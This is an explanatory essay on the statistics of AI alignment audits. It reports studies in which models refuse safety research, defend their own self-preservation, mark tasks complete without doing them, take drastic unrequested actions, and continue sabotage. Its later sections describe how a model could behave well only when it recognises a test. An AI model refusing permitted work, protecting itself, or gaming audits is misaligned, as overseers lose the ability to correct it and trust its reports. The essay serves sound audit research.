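An auditor searching for a hidden objective can argue that prevalence doesn't matter, since a search needs only one confirmed case. Suppose that 1 percent of a model's traffic involves suspicious situations, such as tasks with unguarded passwords, and that the model misbehaves in 2 percent of these and in 0.1 percent of everything else. To have a 95 percent chance of catching the misbehavior at least once, an auditor needs about 150 random cases from the suspicious group or about 2,500 from all traffic.

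This is a good argument for oversampling suspicious situations. In *Investigating models for misalignment* (2025), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) named optimising to find failures, while keeping the scenarios realistic, as a key next step for its audits.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that "finding one failure is not the same as estimating its probability". A company that finds a failure also has to decide how urgent it is and whether a fix has made it rarer, and it can't do either from a skewed sample alone. Searching hard for failures also inflates their apparent rate. If each attempt has a 5 percent chance of producing bad behaviour, and the auditor makes ten independent attempts per scenario and keeps the worst, about 40 percent of the scenarios will look bad.

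Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, measured a related effect in Petri. They gave its auditor 235 turns instead of 30, spread over several branches of the same conversation, and selected the branch with the most concerning behaviour. The selected branches were more concerning but far less realistic than those from a method that used about the same computing power to improve realism.

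### Weighting the cases back

Auditors can use the same sample to search and to estimate if they know how likely each case was to be selected. They divide the population into groups, called strata, sample as heavily as they like in each, and correct for the imbalance afterwards. In the following invented example, a model handles 10 million situations, and the auditors test 1,000 suspicious ones and 1,000 others.

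| Stratum | Share of traffic | Cases tested | Hits | Rate | Situations that each case represents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious situations | 1% | 1,000 | 20 | 2% | 100 |
| Everything else | 99% | 1,000 | 1 | 0.1% | 9,900 |

The raw rate is 21 hits in 2,000 cases, or 1.05 percent. Weighting each stratum by its share of traffic gives

0.01 × 2% + 0.99 × 0.1% = 0.119%

so the raw rate is nearly nine times too high. The same correction can be made case by case with inverse-probability weighting. Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*, use its standard form, the Horvitz-Thompson estimator:

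estimate = (1/N) × Σ (Zᵢ / πᵢ)

Here N is the number of situations in the population, Zᵢ is 1 if the model misbehaves in sampled case i and 0 if it doesn't, and πᵢ is that case's probability of selection. Each suspicious situation had a 1 in 100 chance of selection, so each hit among them counts as 100. Every other situation had a 1 in 9,900 chance, so the one hit among them counts as 9,900. The estimate is (20 × 100 + 1 × 9,900) / 10,000,000, which is again 0.119 percent.

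Weighting removes the bias but leaves a lot of uncertainty. The single hit outside the suspicious stratum accounts for 83 percent of the estimate. The estimate would be 0.02 percent without that hit and 0.22 percent with one more like it. If the observed rates are the true ones, the standard error is 0.099 percentage points, compared with 0.077 for a simple random sample of the same size.

The auditors therefore still have to trade off estimation against search. Neyman allocation gives the most precise estimate by assigning cases to each stratum in proportion to its size multiplied by the standard deviation of its outcomes. Here it would assign only 86 of the 2,000 cases to the suspicious stratum. The standard error would fall to 0.073 points, but the auditors could expect fewer than four hits to study instead of 21.

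Neyman allocation also requires a good guess about where results vary. Fogliato and colleagues tested several designs on image classifiers, grouping images into strata by how well they expected the classifier to do. Stratified sampling was about ten times as efficient as simple random sampling on some image collections and no better on others. On one collection, Neyman allocation assigned too few cases to images that the classifier seemed likely to get right, although its results there varied considerably. Auditors who wrongly believed that a group of situations was safe would likewise test too few cases from it, and could miss a hidden objective there.

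Pinterest has used this kind of weighting daily for over a year to measure how often users see content that breaks its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how an item's number of views and its risk score from a safety model determine its chance of selection. A separate language model then labels the selected items. If the risk scores become less accurate, the estimate mostly becomes less precise rather than biased, because the weights account for how the scores affected selection.

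Pinterest also adds a small constant to every risk score so that even items that look harmless have some chance of selection. This precaution would be important in an audit too, because if a situation has no chance of selection, weighting can't correct for its absence, and the selection error becomes a coverage error.

### Why invented scenarios have no weights

Auditors usually can't weight the results when an auditing agent such as Petri writes the scenarios. The agent doesn't draw them from a list of real situations, so they have no selection probability of the kind the estimator requires. Auditors with access to the agent's word probabilities could in principle calculate how likely it was to write a particular scenario. But they still wouldn't know how often that situation arises in use, which they also need to calculate the weight.

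Importance sampling of a model's answers to a fixed prompt doesn't have this problem, because the model's own word probabilities define the population of answers. The audits by Lim and Neo are an intermediate case. They knew how they drew the 100 sessions, so they could weight the results back to their pool of 716. They could not do this for the rest of each run, because one model chose where to cut the session and another generated what followed.

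Auditors could sort invented scenarios into groups and use logs to estimate how common each group is in real use. This would correct the mix of groups, but the scenarios within a group might still be much more tempting than their real counterparts.

### When the model refuses

Auditors can also lose cases after choosing them. In the UK institute's audits, for example, two of the four models refused many of the tasks. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models would sabotage safety research if they worked as research assistants inside an AI company. The models were Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. Another copy of Sonnet 4.5 ran the tests, using a version of Petri that imitates the coding tool Claude Code.

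Each scenario specified the aim of the research, the task, whether the research would change the tested model itself, and whether the model worked alone or with a user. The aim might be to make a model less inclined to preserve itself or report wrongdoing, or to make it better at mathematics. Tasks included writing training data and choosing a monitoring system.

Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage. A grader flagged a small share of runs, but human reviewers checked a subset of these and judged every one a false alarm. However, Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often refused to do the safety research. Sometimes they objected to its aim, for instance because they considered a model's self-preservation legitimate in some circumstances. Other times they said they should not help train themselves, or that changes this broad needed human approval. Opus 4.1 refused much less often,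 and GPT-5 showed no similar pattern.

The choice of scenarios may explain part of this difference between models. The team picked the safety-related aims to bring out unusual behaviour, based on its earlier experience with Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The auditing agent, which was instructed to get the model to sabotage the task, also changed some scenarios as it ran them. It sometimes turned a harmless mathematics task into one of solving pupils' homework for them instead of teaching them, which models sometimes refused. When the team removed the sabotage instructions, Sonnet 4.5 refused less often, but Opus 4.5 refused slightly more.

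An open refusal is much better than secret sabotage, but it prevents auditors from seeing what the model would have done if it had accepted the task. The refusals depended mainly on the aim of the research, so the missing cases are not a random subset. A model with a hidden objective of protecting its own values would have most reason to sabotage research that changes those values, and the two Claude models refused this kind of research most.

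How to count the refusals depends on the question. Suppose a model refuses 300 of 1,000 tasks and completes the other 700 without sabotage. If the tasks are treated as a random sample, the rule of three gives the following upper bounds on the sabotage rate.

| Treatment of the 300 refusals | 95% upper bound on sabotage | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as no sabotage | 0.3% | How often will the model sabotage a task if it can also refuse? |
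| Leave them out | 0.4% | How often will it sabotage a task that it accepts? |
| Count them all as possible sabotage | About 30% | How often might it sabotage a task if it couldn't refuse? |

The third question matters if a company later trains the model to refuse less. Its answer is vague because the audit contains no evidence about those 300 tasks. When only a few cases are uncertain, reporting both extremes is more informative. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), a study of security flaws in add-on packages for AI agents, reports a prevalence of 26.1 percent without the uncertain cases and 29.9 percent if all of them count as flawed.

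Some researchers fill in the missing answers instead. *GYROval* (2026), a test of the cultural values that models express, leaves out refusals in its main analysis, then repeats the analysis with each refusal replaced by the question's most common answer. This check is reasonable for a survey of values, but in a sabotage audit the most common outcome is no sabotage, so it would almost always support the reassuring result.

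Refusals can even be the misbehaviour that auditors are looking for. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) examines bias tests that discard refusals before scoring. Such tests can't detect whether a model refuses to help one group of people more often than another.

Refusals are even harder to count in Petri, because its auditor can try again after a refusal. If a model refuses three times and accepts on the fourth attempt, the refusal rate for that scenario is zero on the last branch, 75 percent averaged over branches, and 100 percent if any refusal counts. Souly and colleagues report all three kinds of rate. The last branch shows what a persistent auditor can get the model to do, but its rate understates how often the model would refuse a user's first attempt.

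When the models worked alone, they had a tool for reporting that a task was complete. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 often used it without attempting the task. The auditor then sent automatic reminders, and after two or three the models sometimes reconsidered and did the work. A grader that checked only for sabotage could record an unattempted task as a clean run.

### Newer models and a harder test

In April 2026, AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* extended the tests to 297 scenarios and four newer models: Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. None of them sabotaged the research unprompted, and Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 almost never refused. The results for these two models therefore cover the kinds of tasks that earlier models often refused, which makes them stronger evidence than the first study's, but they don't show what the earlier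 models would have done if they hadn't refused. Even if the 297 scenarios were a random sample of all similar ones, the rule of three would only show that the sabotage rate is below about 1 percent.

AISI also added a much more purposive test. Another model wrote the beginning of a sabotage attempt, including its reasoning, and the tested model had to take over partway through. Mythos Preview continued the sabotage in 7 percent of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4 percent, Opus 4.6 in 3 percent and Opus 4.7 in none. When Mythos Preview continued after earlier reasoning about sabotage, its messages to users didn't match its reasoning in 65 percent of cases, compared with 5 to 8 percent for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

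Models may rarely or never inherit work in this state in practice, so these percentages don't estimate how often they would sabotage real research. But the test revealed a difference between models, none of which had sabotaged research in the unprompted scenarios. AISI thinks models that continue sabotage might also be more likely to start it in situations outside its tests, although nobody has established this.

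### Crashes, missing grades and unrealistic runs

Other cases drop out because of technical errors. AISI's *Handling Errors*, part of the guide to its evaluation software Inspect, explains that an evaluation normally stops at the first such error. Users can let it continue, but by default the failed cases then receive no score. Retrying them can also skew the sample. If a bug affects only certain inputs, those inputs get more attempts, and so perhaps more chances to succeed.

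AISI's *Scoring Policy* gives an example of four cases: a right answer, a wrong answer, an error and an unreadable verdict from the grader. The software reports 50 percent accuracy because it counts only the first two. If the error had happened while the model was working, and the user had chosen to score the unfinished work as wrong, accuracy would be 33 percent. If an agent misbehaves mainly in long sessions, like the imagined coding assistant, leaving out runs that crash or time out could remove much of the evidence.

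By default, Inspect scores whatever the model produced and doesn't treat a refusal as an error. In a test of ability, a detected refusal can receive a zero, which is the worst mark. But if an audit gives a 1 for misbehaviour and a 0 for everything else, the same rule records a refusal as no misbehaviour. Missing grades can also go unnoticed in averages. If a case runs twice and only one run gets a grade, the default average uses that grade and counts the whole case as scored.

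Some evidence is lost before the runs or after the grading. Ahlqvist and colleagues dropped 32 of Petri's 181 seed instructions before the runs, some because they triggered content filters. In some of their comparisons, one or two of 50 transcripts had no score because the judge model refused to grade them. These numbers are small, but filters and cautious judges probably remove the most extreme material first. More evidence can be lost when an investigating agent summarizes thousands of transcripts.

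Selecting for realism changes the sample in a different way. In Ahlqvist and colleagues' method, the auditor drafts several versions of each message, and the tested model helps choose the one that looks most like real use. In the original audits, GPT-5.5's concerning behaviour consisted largely of drastic steps that nobody had requested, such as emailing a regulator. It took these steps when it had found documented wrongdoing, had been bluntly ordered to stand down and had no person to turn to. The more realistic audits never combined these conditions, and GPT-5.5 instead raised its concerns with the people it was working for.

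Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed in the opposite direction. It refused in the original audits, where the harmful purpose was stated openly. In the realistic ones, where the harm was part of routine work or introduced gradually, it often complied, even after noting the problem in its reasoning. An auditor would have needed the original runs to find GPT-5.5's emails and the realistic runs to find much of what Sonnet 4.6 was willing to do.

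## What if the model can tell an audit from deployment?

The errors described so far arise from how auditors choose, run and sometimes lose test cases. A model could also cause an error by misbehaving only in situations it judges could not be part of an audit. Adding more cases from the same frame would then never reveal the misbehaviour.

Suppose the imagined coding assistant weakens tests in 2 percent of the sessions that it takes for customers' work, and in none that it takes for an audit. If it recognises every scenario the auditors write, the covered rate in the coverage formula is zero:

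true prevalence = c × 0 + (1 − c) × uncovered rate

Here c is the share of customer sessions that look enough like an audit for the assistant to behave honestly. If c is 5 percent, the true prevalence is 0.95 × 2 percent, or 1.9 percent. The probability of a clean audit is (1 − 0)ⁿ, which is 1 for any number of runs n. After 10 million clean runs, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.00003 percent, which is correct but applies only to sessions that look like an audit. Without an assumption about the other sessions, the overall bound is about 95 percent.

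If a model behaves well because it can tell it is being audited, the resulting error could be a coverage error or a measurement error in survey terms. It is a coverage error if signs of testing count as part of the situation, because the frame then leaves out every situation without them. It is a measurement error if a real session and a good imitation of it count as the same case, because the model's good behaviour in the imitation is then a false reading of that case. The choice of label is a matter of interpretation and doesn't change the total error.

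Recognition need not be perfect. Let m be the share of audit cases that the model mistakes for real use, and r the rate at which it misbehaves in situations that it takes for real. If the mistaken cases tempt it as much as real ones do, it misbehaves in a share m × r of the audit, and the upper bound on r from n clean cases becomes

r ≈ 3/(n × m)

Realism therefore affects the bound the same way a grader's sensitivity does. The next table shows the bound that 10,000 clean cases give, using the exact formula where only one case counts.

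| Share of audit cases that the model takes for real use | Cases that provide evidence | 95% upper bound on r |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 50% | 5,000 | 0.06% |
| 1% | 100 | 3% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 95% |

### Social desirability and strategy

Survey respondents sometimes overstate how often they vote or give to charity, which is called social desirability bias. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (Feng, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) compares evaluation awareness to two related effects in studies of people. Demand characteristics are the cues from which participants guess what a researcher hopes to see, and the Hawthorne effect is a change in people's behaviour when they are observed.

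Reactions like these usually change how often a behavior occurs without eliminating it. Suppose that recognizing the audit halved the coding assistant's rate of weakened tests, from 0.5 to 0.25 percent, in the sessions the auditors' plan allows. The auditors would then need about 1,200 random cases instead of 600 for a 95 percent chance of including a weakened test. Their estimate of prevalence would be half the true value, but a search could still find the behavior.

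Santos-Grueiro (2026) distinguishes incidental awareness from strategic dependence in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*. A model with incidental awareness reacts to features of a test because it learned some regularity too narrowly, while a model with strategic dependence uses those features to pursue different objectives in different contexts. The two can produce identical transcripts. Dubiński and colleagues trained models that gave bad answers mainly when a question resembled their training data, and these models could pass ordinary tests without a strategy.

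Even if a model says it is being tested, that doesn't show it is scheming. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) describes an experiment that used activation steering to strengthen or weaken chosen patterns in the internal activity of the open model GPT-OSS-20b. Strengthening patterns related to sycophancy raised evaluation awareness about as much as strengthening patterns related to scheming. Some models that mention a test may therefore be trying to please the tester. However, the experiment used only one small model, and the result depends on whether the researchers labelled the patterns correctly.

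### How well models recognise tests

Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.2's evaluation awareness in three ways across real ChatGPT conversations, simulated deployment and six groups of traditional tests. First, they asked a separate copy of GPT-5.2 whether each transcript came from real use or an evaluation. Second, a monitor checked whether the model's reasoning explicitly mentioned an alignment test. Third, another monitor looked for metagaming, which is reasoning about the oversight process.

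| Source of the transcripts | Detector classed them as tests | Reasoning mentioned an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| Four tests of ability | 98.89–100% | 0% | 0.84–29.06% |

The detector relied largely on obvious formatting, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Many of its false alarms in real traffic came from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork. In the reward hacking tests, the detector flagged every transcript as a test, but the model mentioned an alignment test in only 1.2 percent of them. Counting such mentions can therefore greatly understate how recognisable a test is.

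If we assume that a model with a hidden objective would make the same judgements as the detector, we can put these figures into the formula for r. Only about one of 10,000 clean scheming tests would provide evidence, compared with about 9,500 of 10,000 clean simulated conversations. But the assumption is uncertain, because the detector judged finished transcripts and answered a direct question, and a model in the middle of a task might notice less. The model might also hold back from pursuing its hidden objective whenever it had any doubt that it was deployed, in which case even the simulated conversations would provide less evidence than their number suggests.

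Souly and colleagues tested whether coding agents recognise a test by its task or by its environment. They summarised real Claude Code sessions from their own institute and had their testing software recreate the tasks. When models compared a real session with a recreated one, most did worse than chance at picking the test, and the best was right 62 percent of the time. The models still rated the sabotage scenarios as more test-like than real sessions. Because the same software produced both kinds of test, the models probably recognised these scenarios by their tasks. Few companies currently give a model the high-stakes work that such scenarios involve.

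Souly and colleagues argue that suspicion caused by the task does little harm if the same tasks arise in deployment, because the model would be equally suspicious there. This is reasonable if the model reacts only to the task. Auditors would still need to know that the deployment tasks will be similar and that nothing else distinguishes the audit from deployment.

In these sabotage scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 36.3 percent of runs when it could reason first, and the early version of Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1 percent. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, considered whether it was under evaluation in 96 percent of runs in one of the institute's pre-release tests. The scenarios may differ from the earlier ones, so the increase isn't a precise measure of a trend. Chow (2026), in *Like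 US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months.

Part of the increase may come from the way companies train models to reason. Feng and colleagues examined three stages in the training of the open model OLMo 3. The model's stated awareness was similar after the first two stages, which used example answers and comparisons between answers, but rose substantially after the third, which rewarded answers that a program could check.

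A model that doesn't mention testing may still have recognised the test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) finds that a model can internally distinguish tests from real use but rarely say so, and that the internal signal doesn't necessarily predict how strongly it affects the output. Models can also now do more reasoning without writing it out. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the UK institute's findings, GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from a previous limit of about 6 minutes. Noticing a test probably takes much less reasoning than solving these problems.

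The UK institute had warned of such changes in May. For *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 experts and concluded that current oversight depends on properties of AI systems that are likely to erode. They identify "evaluation gaming", in which a model recognises an evaluation and changes its behaviour in response, as one growing threat that already endangers the validity of some alignment audits. The experts disagreed about whether evidence from honeypots, scenarios built to tempt a model into misbehaving, is meaningful. The institute's December technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), found that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than expected.

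### Does awareness change behaviour?

Recognition alone would not invalidate an audit, since a model could recognize every test and still behave as it does in deployment. The simplest evidence on whether recognition changes behavior compares runs in which a model mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't. *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark of models that control robots, found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 percent of hazardous episodes with signs of test awareness and 39 percent of those without. But the episodes that looked most like tests may have had the most obvious dangers, so the comparison doesn't establish that awareness caused the difference. In one episode, the model suspected a simulation and considered that refusing might be the correct answer. It then decided that the test probably required it to pour the liquid, and did so.

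One way to isolate the effect of awareness is to tell the model that it is being tested and keep everything else the same. *Value Leakage* (2026) studies how models' own values bias their answers. Adding a sentence before each prompt to say that it was part of an evaluation designed to test behaviour made the models mention evaluation more often and greatly reduced the bias. An audit could therefore underestimate this bias if the models recognise that they are being audited.

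A larger effect may have appeared between two versions of the same model. In the LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a honeypot prompt, saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 cheated fell from 34 to 7 percent, while Fable 5.1's share fell only from 57 to 53 percent. Across a set of honeypots, Fable 5.2 cheated about a third as often as Claude Opus 5.5, but it still cheated on an ordinary programming task with flawed scoring.

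If these results hold up, Fable 5.2 scores low in honeypots partly because it is responding to the honeypots themselves. The evidence is limited, though. peralice did the work in a couple of days, calls it tentative, and chose this prompt change because it seemed the most telling.

In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, restriction or obstacle and has to decide what to do. They compared six models' decisions in tests with similar decisions in real use. All six did worse in the tests, and the gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong guess about what the test measured.

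Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the agents. Saying only that they were under evaluation made no significant difference, but stating the evaluation's objective shifted the results substantially, in one direction when the stated objective was correct and in the other when it was incorrect. An agent that believes a test measures persistence, for example, might ignore a warning that it would respect in real work. Awareness can therefore make an audit overestimate misbehaviour as well as underestimate it. It is also hard to interpret why the general announcement had no effect, because agents that already suspect a test learn little from being told about it.

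Reducing awareness would avoid that problem. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model that researchers trained to write a special marker whenever it believes it is being evaluated. When they added a statement that the scenario was not an evaluation, the marker almost disappeared. A statement that the model was deployed had a much weaker effect, perhaps because a deployed model can still be evaluated. But such statements help only if the model believes them, and a model with a hidden objective would have reason to doubt them.

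Researchers can instead weaken the model's awareness of being tested by changing its internal activity. A forum thread by Ivanov quotes an Anthropic system card on such an experiment. Inhibiting one internal pattern associated with testing made the model mention evaluation less often and moderately increased its misaligned behaviour. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, had found no serious misalignment in early tests of the model. But the model had mentioned being evaluated so often that Apollo did not think its tests could provide much evidence without substantial further work.

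The change in awareness may not explain the whole increase. Feng and colleagues point out that a pattern associated with testing can overlap with one that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Weakening the first would then also weaken refusals directly, regardless of any change in awareness. A 2025 steering experiment by Abdelnabi and Salem, which found changes in compliance with harmful requests, has the same problem.

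To separate the two effects, Feng and colleagues looked for neurons that behaved differently in sentences where a model mentioned a test than in the rest of its reasoning. They held 5,000 of these neurons at their usual level in the rest of the reasoning. Across several models and benchmarks, this reduced the rate of stated awareness from 12.6–51.8 percent to at most 1.4 percent. Doing the same to random neurons had little effect.

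Refusals also fell in QwQ-32B, even in answers whose reasoning would not have mentioned a test. Written statements of awareness accounted for only 4 to 10 percent of this fall. When the researchers preserved the neurons' direct contribution to refusal, about half of the fall disappeared. The other half could still reflect awareness that the model didn't state. These results concern refusals in one open model, but they give good reason not to attribute every change after steering to a belief about testing.

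AI companies could report more clearly how evaluation awareness affects behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines the company's analysis of Mythos 5.2. An automated investigator with access to the model's internal activity judged that awareness shaped a substantive choice in 43 percent of audit transcripts, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much. Without that estimate, readers can't correct the audit's results even roughly.

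If a model recognises a test, this mainly undermines clean results, and any bad behaviour still counts against it. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), written after an incident in which a model treated real people as simulated, advises evaluators to treat misbehaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

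### Tests must be safe, but deployment is not

Some safety researchers argue that auditors can never remove every clue that a model is being audited. Auditors can't give an untrusted model real power to do harm, so they have to remove, restrict or imitate anything dangerous. They can imitate a bank's payment system, for example, but they can't let the model move customers' money. A useful deployment gives the model at least some real power to do harm. If a model could tell whether its actions had real consequences, it could tell deployment from an audit.

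A model that can tell an audit from deployment would only need to identify a few real situations in which it could do serious damage, and behave well everywhere else. In the coverage formula, c could then be 99.9 percent and the covered rate zero, while the remaining 0.1 percent of situations could contain all the harm.

The same problem affects attempts to measure awareness before a release. Researchers can ask a model to distinguish invented tests from an invented deployment, but both have to be safe, so the invented deployment is in that respect also a test. A model that fails to tell them apart could still recognise a live system. Researchers can use records of real deployments instead, but a model reading a record doesn't have the power to act that it would have in deployment. A model with a hidden objective might also deliberately answer the researchers' questions badly.

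Researchers could try to show that their invented pair is easier to tell apart than real audits and real use, and that the model still fails to do it. That requires knowing how hard it is to tell real audits from real use, which is what they set out to measure.

The argument shows that the two settings differ, but not that a particular model can tell them apart. It also applies much less to ordinary chat than to agents with access to money, servers or other people's accounts, because in chat the model only writes text and a replayed conversation can be nearly identical to the original.

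### Why good behaviour can't identify a goal

Santos-Grueiro makes a more general argument, which does not depend on danger. Let θ be a hypothesis about a model's alignment, such as "it follows its developers' intentions everywhere". Each hypothesis determines a policy

π(a | h, z)

which is the probability of action a after the history of interaction h, given a signal z. The signal can be any information correlated with the test. It need not identify the test with certainty, and a policy is evaluation-aware if it depends on such a signal.

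An audit E can observe only a finite set of histories. Two hypotheses θ and θ′ are equivalent under E if they give every possible set of audit results D the same probability:

P(D | θ) = P(D | θ′) for all D

An audit can verify a hypothesis about a model only if no other hypothesis predicts the same audit results with the same probabilities. Suppose one model is aligned everywhere, and a second behaves identically wherever the audit can look but pursues another goal elsewhere. Both models are equally likely to produce any given set of audit results, so auditors can't determine from the results alone which model they have, however many times they repeat the audit.

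Bayes' theorem shows what this does to an auditor's beliefs:

P(aligned | D) / P(conditional | D) = [P(aligned) / P(conditional)] × [P(D | aligned) / P(D | conditional)]

Here "conditional" refers to the second model. The last ratio is 1, so the audit doesn't change the odds between the two models. If an auditor considered the aligned model 50 times as likely as the conditional one before the audit, it is still 50 times as likely after a clean result. The audit can greatly reduce the probability of a third possibility, a model that misbehaves everywhere.

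Santos-Grueiro also trained a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, to show that a conditional policy is possible in practice. It complied perfectly when a prompt contained explicit signs of evaluation, but diverged when the prompt only implied the same intent. Santos-Grueiro trained in this behaviour deliberately, so the experiment shows that ordinary fine-tuning can produce such a model, but not how often normal training does.

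The theorem depends on assumptions about which policies a model can have and what auditors can observe, and in one sense it is unsurprising. Any finite set of observations fits more than one theory, yet engineers still trust bridges after testing them. AI models differ from bridges because training might favour a policy that distinguishes tests from use, whereas nothing makes a bridge hold up better during an inspection. How worried auditors should be therefore depends mainly on how likely training is to produce such a policy, which the theorem does not estimate.

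According to Santos-Grueiro, tests can still find specific failures, measure how well a model withstands known changes to a prompt, and put an upper bound on how common misbehaviour is under the tested conditions. Concluding more than this would require information beyond the model's inputs and outputs, such as evidence about its internal workings.

### Can auditors limit what a model recognises?

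One reply is that current models have limited abilities, so a model that tries to behave well only during audits may fail in practice. A model that misbehaves often would have to recognise tests very reliably. If it misbehaves in 2 percent of the situations it takes for real, and auditors run 10,000 cases, it must recognise at least 99.65 percent of the cases as tests to have a better than even chance of a clean audit. If it misbehaves in only one in 10,000 of the situations it takes for real, recognising 31 percent of the cases is enough for the same chance.

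GPT-5.2's detector scored above 99.65 percent on the scheming and reward hacking tests, which weakens this reply for traditional audits. It scored far lower on simulated deployment, and the models that Souly and colleagues tested had trouble recognizing recreated coding sessions. A model that acts less often to avoid discovery also gives up opportunities to pursue its objective, although a few actions might be enough to do serious harm. It would also have to hide from interpretability tools, which examine its internal activity and don't rely on its answers.

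Some researchers have proposed using human red-teamers to estimate an upper limit on evaluation awareness, even when the tests are safe and deployment is dangerous. Skilled people would look for clues that distinguish the two settings, and auditors could remove any they found. If the team found no reliable clue, a model of roughly human ability probably wouldn't find one either. This would provide some evidence about real deployment before the model had access to it. But the team could miss a clue because nobody thought of it, or because models may notice regularities that people overlook. The limit would also become less reliable as models surpass the team.

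Replaying real traffic removes the cues that come from invented tests. Williams and colleagues' detector classed simulated and real conversations as tests at almost the same rate, and none of the three measures differed between the two by more than a factor of 2.6. Replay is the strongest practical response so far for chat models. For agents, auditors still have to simulate the tools or restrict what they can do, so the test again differs from deployment in the situations where a hidden objective could cause the most harm.

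## How reliable are the graders and internal tools that score the sample?

Realistic test cases help only if someone notices what the model does in them. Auditors usually leave this to a grader, often another language model. Some auditors also examine the model's internal activity, hoping to find a hidden objective that its behaviour in the audit doesn't reveal. Graders make errors, and the internal tools often depend on a sample of situations, as the audit does.

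### The choice of grader

The bound for a clean audit, 3/(n × Se), assumes the grader's sensitivity (Se) is known. In practice, sensitivity depends on which model grades and how the auditors word its instructions. Messing's framework, total evaluation error, estimates how much a result would change if evaluators made such choices differently.

The framework treats each score as an overall average plus several deviations. One deviation belongs to the item (in an audit, a transcript), one to the wording of the prompt and one to the judge, which is Messing's term for a grader. There are also interactions, for instance when one judge is strict only about medical advice, and random differences between repeated runs. In simplified form, the variance of the average score is

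I/N + P/V + J/M + IJ/(N × M) + R/(N × V × M × K)

Here N is the number of items, V the number of wordings, M the number of judges and K the number of runs of each combination. I, P and J are the variances between items, wordings and judges, IJ is the variance from the item-by-judge interaction, and R is the variance between repeated runs. Adding items shrinks every term that contains N but does not change J/M.

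An ordinary margin of error reflects only the differences between items. Suppose, for illustration, that one grader flags about 10 percent of transcripts, and that graders of this kind typically deviate from their common average by 2 percentage points. Ignoring smaller terms, the usual 95 percent interval becomes less likely to contain that average as the audit grows, because the interval narrows while the grader's deviation stays the same.

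| Transcripts | Reported margin | Margin including choice of grader | How often the reported interval contains the graders' common average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±5.9 points | ±7.1 points | 90% |
| 1,000 | ±1.9 points | ±4.3 points | 60% |
| 10,000 | ±0.6 points | ±4.0 points | 23% |

As the sample grows, the interval narrows around the rate that this grader would report, which may be far from the average over all graders. The Facebook vaccination survey had a similar problem, since its size made a wrong figure look precise. Messing found the same pattern in data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. Intervals based on one judge and one wording were reasonably accurate with 100 comparisons, but with 2,000 they contained the average over all judges and wordings only 78 percent of the time.

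In Messing's sample of 141 responses to safety prompts, three judges rated about 94 percent as safe and disagreed mainly about the rest, which were borderline. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8 percent of the variance in the average score, and the item-by-judge interaction accounted for another 16.7 percent. The wording of the prompt alone accounted for less than 0.5 percent, although some judges reacted to wording more than others.

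Messing projects that using three graders and three wordings instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49 percent, at nine times the cost. Increasing to five wordings and eight repeated runs would cut it by only another 5 percent, at 120 times the original cost. Auditors with a limited budget should therefore add a second and third grader before they pay for repeated runs.

Graders matter less when there is an answer key. On a multiple-choice test, differences between questions accounted for about 80 percent of the variance and prompt wording for less than 3 percent. But Messing had excluded one prompt that left out the instruction to answer with a letter and so produced many cut-off answers. If he had scored these as wrong, prompt wording would have accounted for 70 percent of the variance, so a small technical error can outweigh every other source of variation.

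Evaluators can also exploit this variation. On Chatbot Arena, a developer could submit 27 variants of a model and publish only the best score. Messing calculates that averaging over three judges and five wordings would reduce the expected gain from this selective reporting by 43 percent. A company that tried several graders and reported the lowest rate of misbehaviour would make its model look safer than it is. It can prevent this by committing to its graders before seeing the results, as Williams and colleagues did for their forecasts.

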